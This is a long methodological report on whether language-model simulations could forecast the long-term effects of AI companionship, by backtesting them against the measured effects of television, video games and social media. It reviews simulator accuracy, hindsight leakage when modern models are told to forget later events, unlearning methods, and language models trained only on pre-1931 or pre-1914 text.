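# Testing simulations of long-term technology effects on television, video games and social media

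## The question and the proposed test

AI companionship is the sustained use of a conversational AI as a friend, partner or confidant. Nobody knows what ten or twenty years of it do to a person, because nobody has lived with such a companion for that long. Some researchers hope to get an early answer by simulation. They would have a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) play a person who spends years with a companion, and then question the simulated person.

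A language model will produce an answer to almost any question, so its simulations of a technology's long-term effects need to be tested. One proposed test uses television, video games and social media. Researchers measured some of the effects of each after it had spread through whole populations. A language model whose training text stops before one of these technologies spread could simulate people living with it, and researchers could compare the simulated effects with the measured ones.

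### Why a laboratory cannot answer it

The ideal experiment would recruit several thousand people, randomly assign half to use an AI companion and the other half to go without one, and compare the groups after twenty years. Existing trials of AI companions mostly last weeks, and a trial lasting decades would not work. People in the group without companions would get them anyway. The companion would also change, so the results would describe a product no longer on sale. Assigning children to grow up with an artificial confidant would be unethical. Some of the effects that worry people would also reach those who don't use companions. If half a town stops going out in the evening, the other half has fewer people to meet, whichever group they are in. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who describe a platform for simulating societies in *SOCIOVERSE2*, argue more generally that field experiments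 are costly, hard to reproduce and ethically constrained. In a simulated society, the researcher controls the population, its surroundings and the intervention.

The gap is especially awkward when a choice changes the person making it. Suppose somebody wants to know whether people would want a life with AI companions. Asking them beforehand would not settle the question, because they do not know what they would become. Asking them twenty years later would not settle it either, because the companion will have helped form their tastes, and they may be content because life is good or because they have stopped missing what they lost. To make an informed choice, a person would at least need a description of who they would probably become, including how lonely they would be, how many friends they would have and what they would care about. A simulation might supply that factual forecast, but the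 person would still have to judge whether to welcome the change.

### What a simulator does

A simulator is a language model, or a program built on one, that plays human subjects and reports how they behave or change. A run begins with a description of a person, which may be one line of demographics or the transcript of a two-hour interview. The researcher then describes an exposure, such as a companion app the person starts using at nineteen. The program advances simulated time, and at the end the model fills in a questionnaire as that person.

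Short studies skip the simulated time and put everything in a prompt. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) includes an example. It begins "You are a survey participant", then gives a profile with background facts and earlier questionnaire answers, followed by the study materials. It tells the model to answer as this specific person likely would, and consistently across questions.

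Simulating years also requires modelling how behaviour changes the environment. Zhang and colleagues use P for the population, E for its environment, and f for the function that produces behaviour from them, which can be a language model or a simple rule. Behaviour at step t is Bₜ = f(P, Eₜ), and it helps shape the next environment, Eₜ₊₁ = g(Eₜ, Bₜ). For example, a student who talks to a companion every evening in March sees less of her friends, and in April they call less often. To study an intervention, the researcher changes E at a chosen step and runs two branches from there, one with the companion and one without, keeping P and f the same.

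The two branches give the simulator something no trial can have. A real person either had the companion or did not, and a trial must compare different people. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a simulator can observe the same subject both ways. If m(1; xᵢ) is the model's answer for person i with the exposure and m(0; xᵢ) the answer without it, the effect on that person is

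τᵢ = m(1; xᵢ) − m(0; xᵢ),

and the average of τᵢ over everyone simulated is the predicted effect. The subtraction removes the noise that comes from comparing different people. It does nothing about a model that is simply wrong about what the exposure does, and that error goes straight into τ. Long runs bring a further trouble. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of the field, warn that simulated people tend towards inconsistency over extended runs, particularly when their identity and history depend on text that the program must keep retrieving from a memory store. Twenty simulated years is a very extended run.

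A researcher can instead use the model as a forecaster, describing the study and asking for the result without simulating any people. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can large language models help predict results*, using a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the effects the experiment found (1 would be a perfect straight-line match, 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

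Asking a model directly for a population's answers can also be more accurate than simulating individuals. Researchers at Prolific, a company that supplies human survey participants and so has an interest in the outcome, surveyed 996 Americans and tried to reproduce their answers with a model. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that having the model play individuals from demographic profiles produced three times the error of asking it for the overall distribution. Any historical test of a simulator should therefore also run a plain forecaster, to show whether the simulator's added complexity improves the predictions. The simulator also offers more detail about which people change, in what order, and by what route.

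In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical account of the field written for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) distinguishes measurement from forecasting. A measurement must refer to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast concerns an outcome that has not happened yet. Replacing people with a model looks perverse when the aim is to measure their opinions, but Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast, since nobody insists that one must talk to voters to predict an election. The long-run effects of AI companionship do not exist yet, so whatever a simulator produces about them is a forecast, and the simulator should be judged on how accurate its forecasts have been.

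### How simulators do on short studies

Researchers compare effects measured on different scales by expressing them in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the typical spread of a measure among people. The size of an effect is the exposed group's average minus the unexposed group's average, divided by that spread. On a bell-shaped measure, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an effect of 0.5 moves the same person to about the 69th.

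The largest test of simulations against experiments began as a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, all preregistered (with plans filed in advance). GPT-4 played the participants in each condition, and the difference between its answers across conditions was the predicted effect. Predictions correlated 0.85 with the real effects. The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and reports that the model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. On a second archive, made up of 15 megastudies (very large trials that compare many interventions at once), the correlations were lower but still comparable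 to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The model was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their sizes. It systematically overestimated the sizes, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the paper.

Surveys allow a closer look, because a simulated person's answers can be compared with the real person's. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised with newer models), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes and behaviour), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and went through five published experiments. They repeated these measures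 two weeks later, which shows how consistent people's own responses are. A model then simulated each participant using varying amounts of information about them.

| Predicting a person's General Social Survey answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulator given demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulator given the interview | 69.4% |
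| Simulator given interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer, which takes no knowledge of the individual, scores 75% when divided by the last line, 79.5. The demographic simulator, the cheap and common kind, scores barely higher. People who like simulators tend to use this scale, on which a score of 72.8 becomes an impressive 92%.

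Park and colleagues' other results matter more for forecasting a technology's effects. In the five experiments, simulators ranked the effects well (a correlation of 0.92 for the best-informed version, though across only five studies) but overstated their size, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographics alone and 4.9 with interview and survey together. One experiment found an effect of only 0.04 in the human participants, while the demographic simulator produced a statistically significant 0.23 and the survey-based one a significant effect in the opposite direction. In the money games, adding interviews did not make the simulations more accurate, and simulated players stayed closer than real ones to the choice that earns most. If simulated users of a companion app are similarly sensible, a simulator would presumably miss much of the late-night use that people regret.

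Simulations repeatedly find effects where none exist. Cui and colleagues, in *Can AI replace human subjects?*, reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. Where the original had found no effect, the simulated version reported a significant one 71.6% of the time. *The AI interviewer*, a later paper that summarizes this work, reports that the simulations recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, in which an effect depends on something else, such as who the person is. It would be an interaction, for example, if a companion helped isolated people and harmed sociable ones. The same paper cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which language models predicted the outcomes of 276 economic field experiments with about 78% accuracy. Simulations of media experiments, which are closest to this report's subject, have also done fairly well. *Evaluating the Use of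 Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a project whose AI personas reproduced most of the main findings.

More recent work shows progress but also familiar problems. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trained models further on 210 past experiments with 400,491 participants, and their predictions for unseen studies came 26% closer to the human answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, but an ordinary statistical model using demographics got 76.8%. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, in which Smith and colleagues compared synthetic respondents with the center's own polls. The synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic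 groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

The simulations seem to succeed partly because the questions are familiar. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report from the polling firm Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump. The error rose to as much as 12.8 points on questions that were newer or had drawn less attention. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results, but the pattern is what one would expect of a system trained on many articles about presidential approval. Such a system would have very little material on the effects of a technology that nobody has lived with for long.

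### The quarrel over validation

Most critics of simulation accept that it can look realistic, but they question how much that realism proves. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations in which many language-model agents interact, and found that many rely solely on someone's judgement that the agents are "believable". They apply an older standard, operational validity, which requires a simulation's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose across the whole range of situations to which its makers mean to apply it. Even the most rigorous studies in their review did not adequately show this. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* states a narrower objection. A simulator may reproduce how opinions are distributed across a population today and still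 be wrong about what would change them.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a simulation's output can depend heavily on the layout of the prompt. They had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or to betray the other. Every prompt described the player as a strategic agent out to maximise its own payoff, and only the layout varied, between prose, a bulleted list and a table. Changing the layout shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one leading model but by only one point in another, a difference nobody could have predicted without testing both models.

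Simulated people may also be too similar to one another. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half checked whether simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. Most of those that checked found too little variety. A simulation with too little variety may show an average reaction to a new technology and miss the people the technology harms.

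In *Position*, the best-known defence of language-model simulations, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) call them a promising research method. They accept most of the faults and group them into five challenges: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, answers that are too agreeable, humanlike answers from unhumanlike mechanisms, and failure in situations unlike those already studied. They argue that all five are tractable and that most studies have tried only a small fraction of the available remedies. They consider simulation already good enough for pilot studies, where a false alarm does little harm. Anthis told Stanford's news service in July 2025 that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements.

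That year has passed, and the optimism looks about half right. In Park and colleagues' revised results, adding interviews and surveys to the prompt closed roughly half the gap between demographic simulations and real people on seven of eight known distortions. It eliminated none of them, and the eighth, over-rational play in money games, did not change. Taillandier and colleagues still called precise numerical prediction with unconstrained language models "methodologically unsupported" in October 2026. They accept exploratory use only if a result holds when the random seed, wording or model changes.

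Both camps are arguing about short studies. In the survey experiments, participants read something and answered questions about it. Long-run forecasts about AI companionship fall under the fifth challenge on the defenders' list, situations unlike those already studied. A correlation of 0.85 on survey experiments is rather weak evidence that the simulator can make such forecasts accurately. By the standard of operational validity, the simulator needs to be tested on years of exposure to something new.

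### The backtest in four steps

The proposal supplies such a test by going backwards.

1. Choose a technology whose effects researchers have since measured, and a language model whose training text ends before the technology spread.
2. Describe the technology to the model in terms that people of the time could have understood, and run simulated people forward for years, with it and without it.
3. Compare the simulated effects with the measured ones, in direction and in size.
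4. Put AI companionship through the same procedure with a current model, and let the score from the third step decide how much weight the result deserves.

This kind of test is called a backtest. It gives a forecasting method only what was known at a past date and scores it on what happened next. Investors use backtests on trading rules. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text is supposed to be in its training data. The strictest way to meet the first step is to use a time-locked model, which is trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date.

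The second step produces a retrodiction, a "forecast" of something that has already happened, made without using the outcome. The test depends on keeping that outcome from the model. Leakage is any route by which information from after the cutoff reaches the model, whether through its training text, later training, or the question itself. The question is the easiest route to overlook. Asking a model with a 1940 cutoff whether television will keep people from club meetings reveals which effect later scholars thought worth measuring. In *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher and colleagues (2023) stipulated early on that a simulated experiment should use no data from the experiment it imitates, since the model might otherwise repeat what it had read. They admitted that this is hard to enforce when somebody else has trained the model. Wu and colleagues think that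 many published "predictions" fail on this point because a model can often identify the event a prompt describes even after the researcher has removed the names and dates.

The third step requires knowing what effects the technology actually had. Comparing viewers with non-viewers is not enough to establish this, because people who bought a television early differed from their neighbours in income and many other ways. The best substitute for random assignment is a natural experiment, in which circumstances exposed some people to the technology and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. One example is the order in which towns got television.

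In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published *Forecasting the Telephone*, which collected predictions about the telephone from its early decades and checked them against later events. The forecasters could not have known what would happen, so there was no leakage. But they chose their own subjects, and only the predictions somebody thought worth printing survive. A researcher can ask a language model a fixed list of questions as many times as they like.

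Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, brought the idea to language models in a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*. In Evans's easy case, researchers would ask a model whose training data ends in 2019 to forecast the years to 2024. The data would contain nothing about the pandemic, so researchers could give the model the early evidence week by week and see whether it predicts the next six months. Harder cases have cutoffs of 1989 or 1600 and would test whether a model can reinvent the web or rediscover Newton's laws. Evans accepts that "a shadow of the future on past data" makes some leakage unavoidable, because what people have kept from a period depends on what they later cared about.

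Evans saw two practical obstacles, the amount of text involved (perhaps 50 trillion words) and the cost of training, upwards of $200 million for a leading model. One remedy is to train a model on text up to a given year and then copy it, leaving one copy as it is and training the other on later text. Another is to have a weaker model, trained on clean old text, write variations on that text for training a stronger one. The archives for earlier decades mostly lack casual writing of the kind now found on social media. The talk treats this as a minor loss, and for scientific invention it may be. It looks more serious for simulating how ordinary people would respond to a television in the living room, because casual writing is where such people appear.

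As of December 2026, no published study appears to have carried out the four steps for television, video games or social media. Two existing studies come close. The experiments paper in *Nature* found that GPT-4's predictions stayed highly correlated with the results of studies not yet published or posted by the model's knowledge cutoff. This was a small backtest on brief survey experiments. Zhang and colleagues used simulated households and firms to estimate economic indices, such as consumer confidence, for dates after their model's cutoff. None of their seven case studies covers how using a technology for years affects its users.

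## Modern models told to forget what they know

The quickest way to run the backtest would be to use one of the strongest current models instead of an old one. A researcher could tell it that the year is 1945 or 2003 and ask what television or social media will do to people. This costs a few dollars and keeps the abilities that make a modern model useful as a simulator, such as staying in character through a long questionnaire. However, the model was trained on accounts of what happened, and the instruction asks it to answer as if it had not been.

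Researchers usually call it simulated ignorance when a modern model is told to forget what it knows. They contrast this with true ignorance, the state of a time-locked model, whose training text ends before the outcome. A model with simulated ignorance can replace a time-locked one only if both make the same forecasts.

### Nine models and 477 questions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, directly compared simulated ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' training cutoffs ran from April 2024 to January 2025. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest cutoff, so the answers were probably in every model's training data. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so their answers could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers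 told every model to use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023. A model that fully followed this instruction would be equally ignorant of the answers to both sets and should forecast both about equally well.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

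Without the instruction to forget what they knew, the models did far better on the questions whose answers they had read. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that the amount of coverage explains the difference, since an election takes up far more of the training text than a company's quarterly figures do.

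Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem and made the leakage harder to see. Reasoning models (those given extra training to work through a problem at length) avoided references to later events in their written reasoning 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than the other models. Yet their average gap between the two sets was larger, at 0.097 against 0.067. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Its reasoning suggested a historical rate of 10–20%, but its forecast was 4%. The model may have adjusted sensibly for a bitter war, or its knowledge of the outcome may have lowered the forecast, and a reader of the reasoning cannot tell which.

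### Were the later questions harder?

A sceptic could reply that the second set was simply harder. The design gives some reason to expect this, because every model was told to pretend that it was January 2023. Since 2025 is further from that date than 2023 is, a model that followed the instruction perfectly should do somewhat worse on the later questions.

Li and colleagues tested two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell before the real cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 and after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek, which had seen the outcomes, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which had not, scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek's lead does not seem to come from being the better forecaster, because GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions that neither model had seen, at 0.21 to 0.23.

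The timing also points to leakage. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. If the cause were questions getting harder over time, both scores would have worsened together. Human forecasters on Metaculus, judged on predictions from a question's first two weeks, scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011. When the models were told to forget what they knew, their average gaps were at least about six times as large. Difficulty may explain some of the gap that remained under that instruction, but it can't explain most of it.

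An earlier study avoided the objection by asking about things that nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, write an outcome as

Y = μ(X; I) + ε,

where X is the text given to the model, I is what people knew at the time, μ is the best forecast anyone could have made from the two, and ε is the remainder, which no amount of skill could have predicted. If a model's forecasts correlate with ε, the model must be using information from outside I. Sarkar and Vafa call this lookahead bias.

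They tested Llama 2, an openly available model, on US House elections, giving it the two candidates' biographies and telling it to use only information from before election day. Even in races decided by 0.5% to 2%, it picked the winner 70–80% of the time. They also gave it the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked for each firm's risks in 2020. "COVID-19", a term that did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers, and in 12.2% when they removed the instruction to ignore later information. The instruction therefore prevented a little under half of these mentions. The share was similar in the Metaculus test, but the two studies measure different things and the match is probably a coincidence.

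Disguising the subject did not work well either. With company names blanked out, GPT-4 still identified the firm in 70% of the calls it was given. Models would presumably still recognize television if a backtest called it "a new household device showing moving pictures".

### Better instructions

The case for pretended ignorance is stronger than these results suggest, because researchers have since found better ways to ask. Success depends a good deal on what the model has to ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports average success rates of 82.5% when a question asks directly about a later fact and 70% when it asks for the older meaning of a word. The rate fell to 19.2% when the question didn't ask about a later event but the event affected the answer. For example, a model told to act as if its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place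 in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later. Questions about television's effects resemble this last kind. A question about how often neighbours will visit each other in 1965 doesn't mention later research, but that research bears on the answer.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, got much better results on such questions by having the model first restate its cutoff in a sentence and then recall relevant facts with their years. Counting only correct answers, success rose from 39% to 59% with Llama 3.3 and from 51% to 66% with GPT-4o. A third model reached about 70%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up events it was supposed to leave out.

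Reasoning models did well in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of the causal questions, while its non-reasoning counterpart succeeded on at most 15%. But that test offers two answers and counts a success when the model switches to the other one, which is easy once it has worked out which answer is forbidden. A model asked for a probability has no forbidden answer to avoid, and what it has read can still affect its estimate.

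In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction "Assume today is May 1, 2009" leaks more later information than "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". A simulator that tells its characters what year it is uses the leakier wording. Ding and colleagues also trained models to criticise answers for using facts from after a given date. In a small model, this cut how often it revealed the outcomes of later events from 76.75% to 0.75%, but when it wrote freely about a topic, leakage fell only from 22% to 14%. Three leading commercial models without this training, including GPT-5.4, revealed later outcomes in 20–42% of cases. These figures count only what a model discloses, so even 0.75% would not rule out the hidden influence that Li and colleagues detected.

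The study closest to the proposed use is *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), in which Lee, Lee and colleagues tested simulated survey respondents. They told the simulated people that they had never heard of an obscure real item, such as psyllium husk, then had them rate both it and an invented twin with a similar-looking name, "Psyllyer humb", on a seven-point scale. When asked, the simulated people never claimed to know the real item. Yet they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points above their twins on average, and the difference appeared in all five models tested. They rated household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points below their twins. The twins may have looked slightly less real, which could account for part of the first result. It is harder to explain the chemical ratings that way, since looking real would presumably not make a product seem more dangerous.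 Nobody gave the same task to humans.

Telling a model more forcefully to forget what it knows may replace one error with another. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models had to write without revealing a secret, and another model then tried to guess the secret from the writing. The guesser was right up to 79% of the time. When the instructions to avoid anything connected with the secret were stronger, the guesser did worse than chance for most models, because their writing now conspicuously avoided it. Under similar instructions, a simulated family of 1948 might show strangely little concern about its new television, and a researcher would mistake this for a failure of foresight.

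### When the answer is a social effect

The outcome of a Metaculus question becomes known on a particular day, whereas the effects of television emerged over decades. A modern model's training data includes hundreds of papers about those effects, along with textbooks, newspaper columns and novels that reflect the same ideas, so there is no single fact to suppress. A model trained on the writing of people who grew up with the notion of a "couch potato" has already learned something about the answer. If heavy coverage made elections hard for models to ignore, the effects of television should be even harder to ignore.

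One encouraging result, from *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is that leakage falls as the pretended date moves further from the event. Under an explicit instruction, GPT-4o gave away the date of a later event in 38% of cases when the pretended date was a week earlier, and in 3.5% when it was a year earlier. A pretended date of 1945 is long before most television research. But those questions asked for the exact date of a disaster or an election, which is easy for a model to exclude, whereas a general belief about what screens do to family life has no obvious date and may slip through. Models also leaked more where they had memorised more, which counts against using the strongest ones.

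Comparing simulated lives with and without a television does not remove this hindsight, because it enters almost entirely through the lives with one. The hindsight may also be inaccurate. A model's training text includes popular alarm about each technology as well as careful measurements, and probably more of the alarm. A model told to forget what it knows could therefore score well by repeating a finding or badly by repeating a scare.

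The most serious difficulty is that nobody could measure how much knowledge of later events had leaked into the forecasts. Li and colleagues could compare results with questions from after each model's real cutoff, but no modern model has a cutoff before television. Sarkar and Vafa's method needs outcomes that nobody could have foreseen, but a thoughtful person in 1945 could have foreseen some of television's effects. A correct forecast might therefore come from good judgement or from memory, so a modern model's score on this backtest has very little value as evidence.

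### Period voices

A simulator of the past also needs characters who think like people of the time, and the evidence on whether models can provide them has changed quickly. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model, trained to date prose by its style, placed most of the results in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples of period writing did not help. Some models also broke character in as many as a fifth of their answers to questions, with disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

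Further training on a few hundred period passages cost $29.50 and made a smaller version of the model much more convincing. Expert readers then tried to pick the one real passage out of four answers to each question. They picked it 56% of the time and the retrained model's answer 30% of the time.

The newest models need less help with style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions from texts published between 1831 and 1930. When GPT-6 Astra writes as if from a particular year, an automatic judge usually dates the result to within about four years. The content is less convincing. On tasks such as writing a passage that a given kind of author might have written, the best score was 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. The models overdo whatever now seems quaint, so characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have,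 and women are exaggeratedly pious.

Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first believable historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on the differences between past and present, rather than from models kept ignorant of the present. That sounds plausible for a chatbot that talks to students, but it doesn't help a backtest, because reflecting on how the past differed requires knowing what came next. Caricature could also distort the results, since a simulated housewife of 1950 who is only pious and domestic may respond to television as people now imagine such a woman would have.

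### Taking the knowledge out

If instructions leave the knowledge in place, researchers could try to remove it. This is unlearning, and most versions alter the model's internal weights using a collection of material to forget. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model alone and correct its output as it writes. They train two small models, one on material to forget and one on material to keep. At each step, every possible next word gets the score

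l̂ = l_P + α(l_keep − l_forget),

where l_P is the large model's own score for the word, the other two terms are the small models' scores, and α sets the strength of the correction. A word that the "forget" model favours more than the "keep" model becomes less likely. The method sharply reduced the large model's recall of company mergers and cost it almost nothing on a general test. It becomes unreliable when the small models expect an answer in a different format from the one the large model is writing.

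A list of mergers is a well-defined set of facts to forget. For television, the collection of material to forget would have to include most of what people wrote after 1945, so the correction would act on nearly every sentence. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), on financial backtests, points out that methods that alter a model's weights need carefully chosen material and risk damaging related knowledge. Here that would include knowledge of how people make friends and spend their evenings. None of these studies removes everything a model knows about the period after a given date.

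Retraining a modern model on older text does not remove its knowledge of later events either. In *Time Machine GPT* (2024), researchers took a model trained on data up to 2022 and trained it further on text from earlier years. It still gave the names of future national leaders a higher probability than a model trained only on text from the earlier period did, and it still recognised "COVID-19".

A gentler approach is to label the training text with dates. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) traces it to work by Dhingra and colleagues in 2022, who gave a model the date of each text as it learned. Such a model can associate facts with periods, but text from every period still shapes the same weights, so a model asked to answer as of 1950 can still draw on later knowledge. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) prevented this by training separate small models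 on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and switching off every model whose slice ends after the date of the question. This cut errors involving future knowledge by up to 15%. The reduction is modest, but that does not imply that later knowledge leaked in, since a model can pick a future answer by guessing. However, the slices begin in 2013, when social media had already spread, and extending them backwards would amount to training new models on old text.

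Forecasting researchers have mostly stopped relying on telling models to pretend they don't know what happened. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting programs, excludes any question that opened before a model's training cutoff, and Li and colleagues recommend the same policy. That rule would exclude every modern model from a test on television.

A modern model could still serve as a comparison. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models trained from scratch with successive yearly cutoffs, and a test of how much hindsight adds. The researchers predict stock returns using both the forecast of a model whose cutoff came before those returns and the difference between that forecast and the latest model's. If including the difference improves the prediction, the latest model's extra knowledge is contributing. The same comparison in a television backtest would need two models of similar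 ability, one with a cutoff before television and one with a cutoff after it.

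## Language models trained only on old text

A time-locked model should have no hindsight to suppress. Several teams have built such models in the last two years. Some call them vintage models, after Evans's talk, and others call them history LLMs.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of these models, talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. Both are tiny by current standards. Even talkie-1930 learned from roughly half a percent as much text as Evans had in mind for a leading model.

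### Finding text with a reliable date

Levine and colleagues collected books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because later works were still under copyright in the United States. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard Library's digitised books.

Publication dates are an unreliable way to exclude text written after the cutoff. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built small Polish models with a 1918 cutoff and found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions among the supposedly old documents. None of them could be identified from the catalogue's date field. Years printed in the text can also mislead. Scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia, and a genuine document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan would be paid off then.

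Open collections of classical Chinese do not record publication dates, so Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Liu then redated the books, deleted passages containing names that indicated a later date, and searched for the same names again. The search found almost none, but this showed only that the deletion had worked. A second search with different markers found at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Developers who check a collection only for the words they used to clean it will miss material like this.

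Talkie's developers also filtered by content, using a program that detects short runs of words typical of later periods and rejects the whole document. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, publishers' details and web addresses, many of which libraries had added long after the books came out.

People were already writing about television in the 1920s. A content filter that treats the word as a sign of later text could therefore weaken a backtest on television, because it would delete speculation that a forecaster in 1930 could have used. Kocur's filter excluded a document for containing the Polish stem for "television" only if the document's spelling also looked modern. The talkie announcement does not explain how its filter treats such words.

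Nearly all of this text comes from scanned pages, and the software that turns page images into text often fails on old type and crowded layouts. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City appears as "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues ran controlled experiments to measure how such errors affect training. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary scans achieved only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to nearly 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, so the team is developing its own transcription system.

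The training is fairly routine, and the supply of clean, dated text limits developers well before money does. Luo and colleagues used only the old text to build the list of word pieces that their model reads and writes, so that it would contain no modern vocabulary. They then trained the model on about two and a half passes through the whole collection. Liu trained a small model, with 983 million parameters, in 21 hours on a single chip, and Kocur's three even smaller models cost about $104.

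### Teaching the model to converse

After this training, a model (called a base model) only continues text. If a researcher types in a question, the model may well respond with more questions. Developers normally teach a model to answer by training it on example conversations. But modern people or modern models wrote nearly all the available examples, so using them would introduce modern knowledge and manners.

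Levine and colleagues therefore took their first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. An encyclopedia entry converts easily into a question and answer. These examples were not enough to make talkie follow instructions well, so in the next stage talkie answered a range of requests, a modern model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) judged the answers, and training pushed talkie towards the preferred ones. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The developers finished by training talkie on selected conversations between it and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

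Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule. If p is a passage from before 1914, V(p) the set of words in it, and A a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", then they accept an answer y only if

every word of y belongs to V(p) ∪ A,

with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. Claude wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The team then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for more answers, which produced 287,860 usable pairs.

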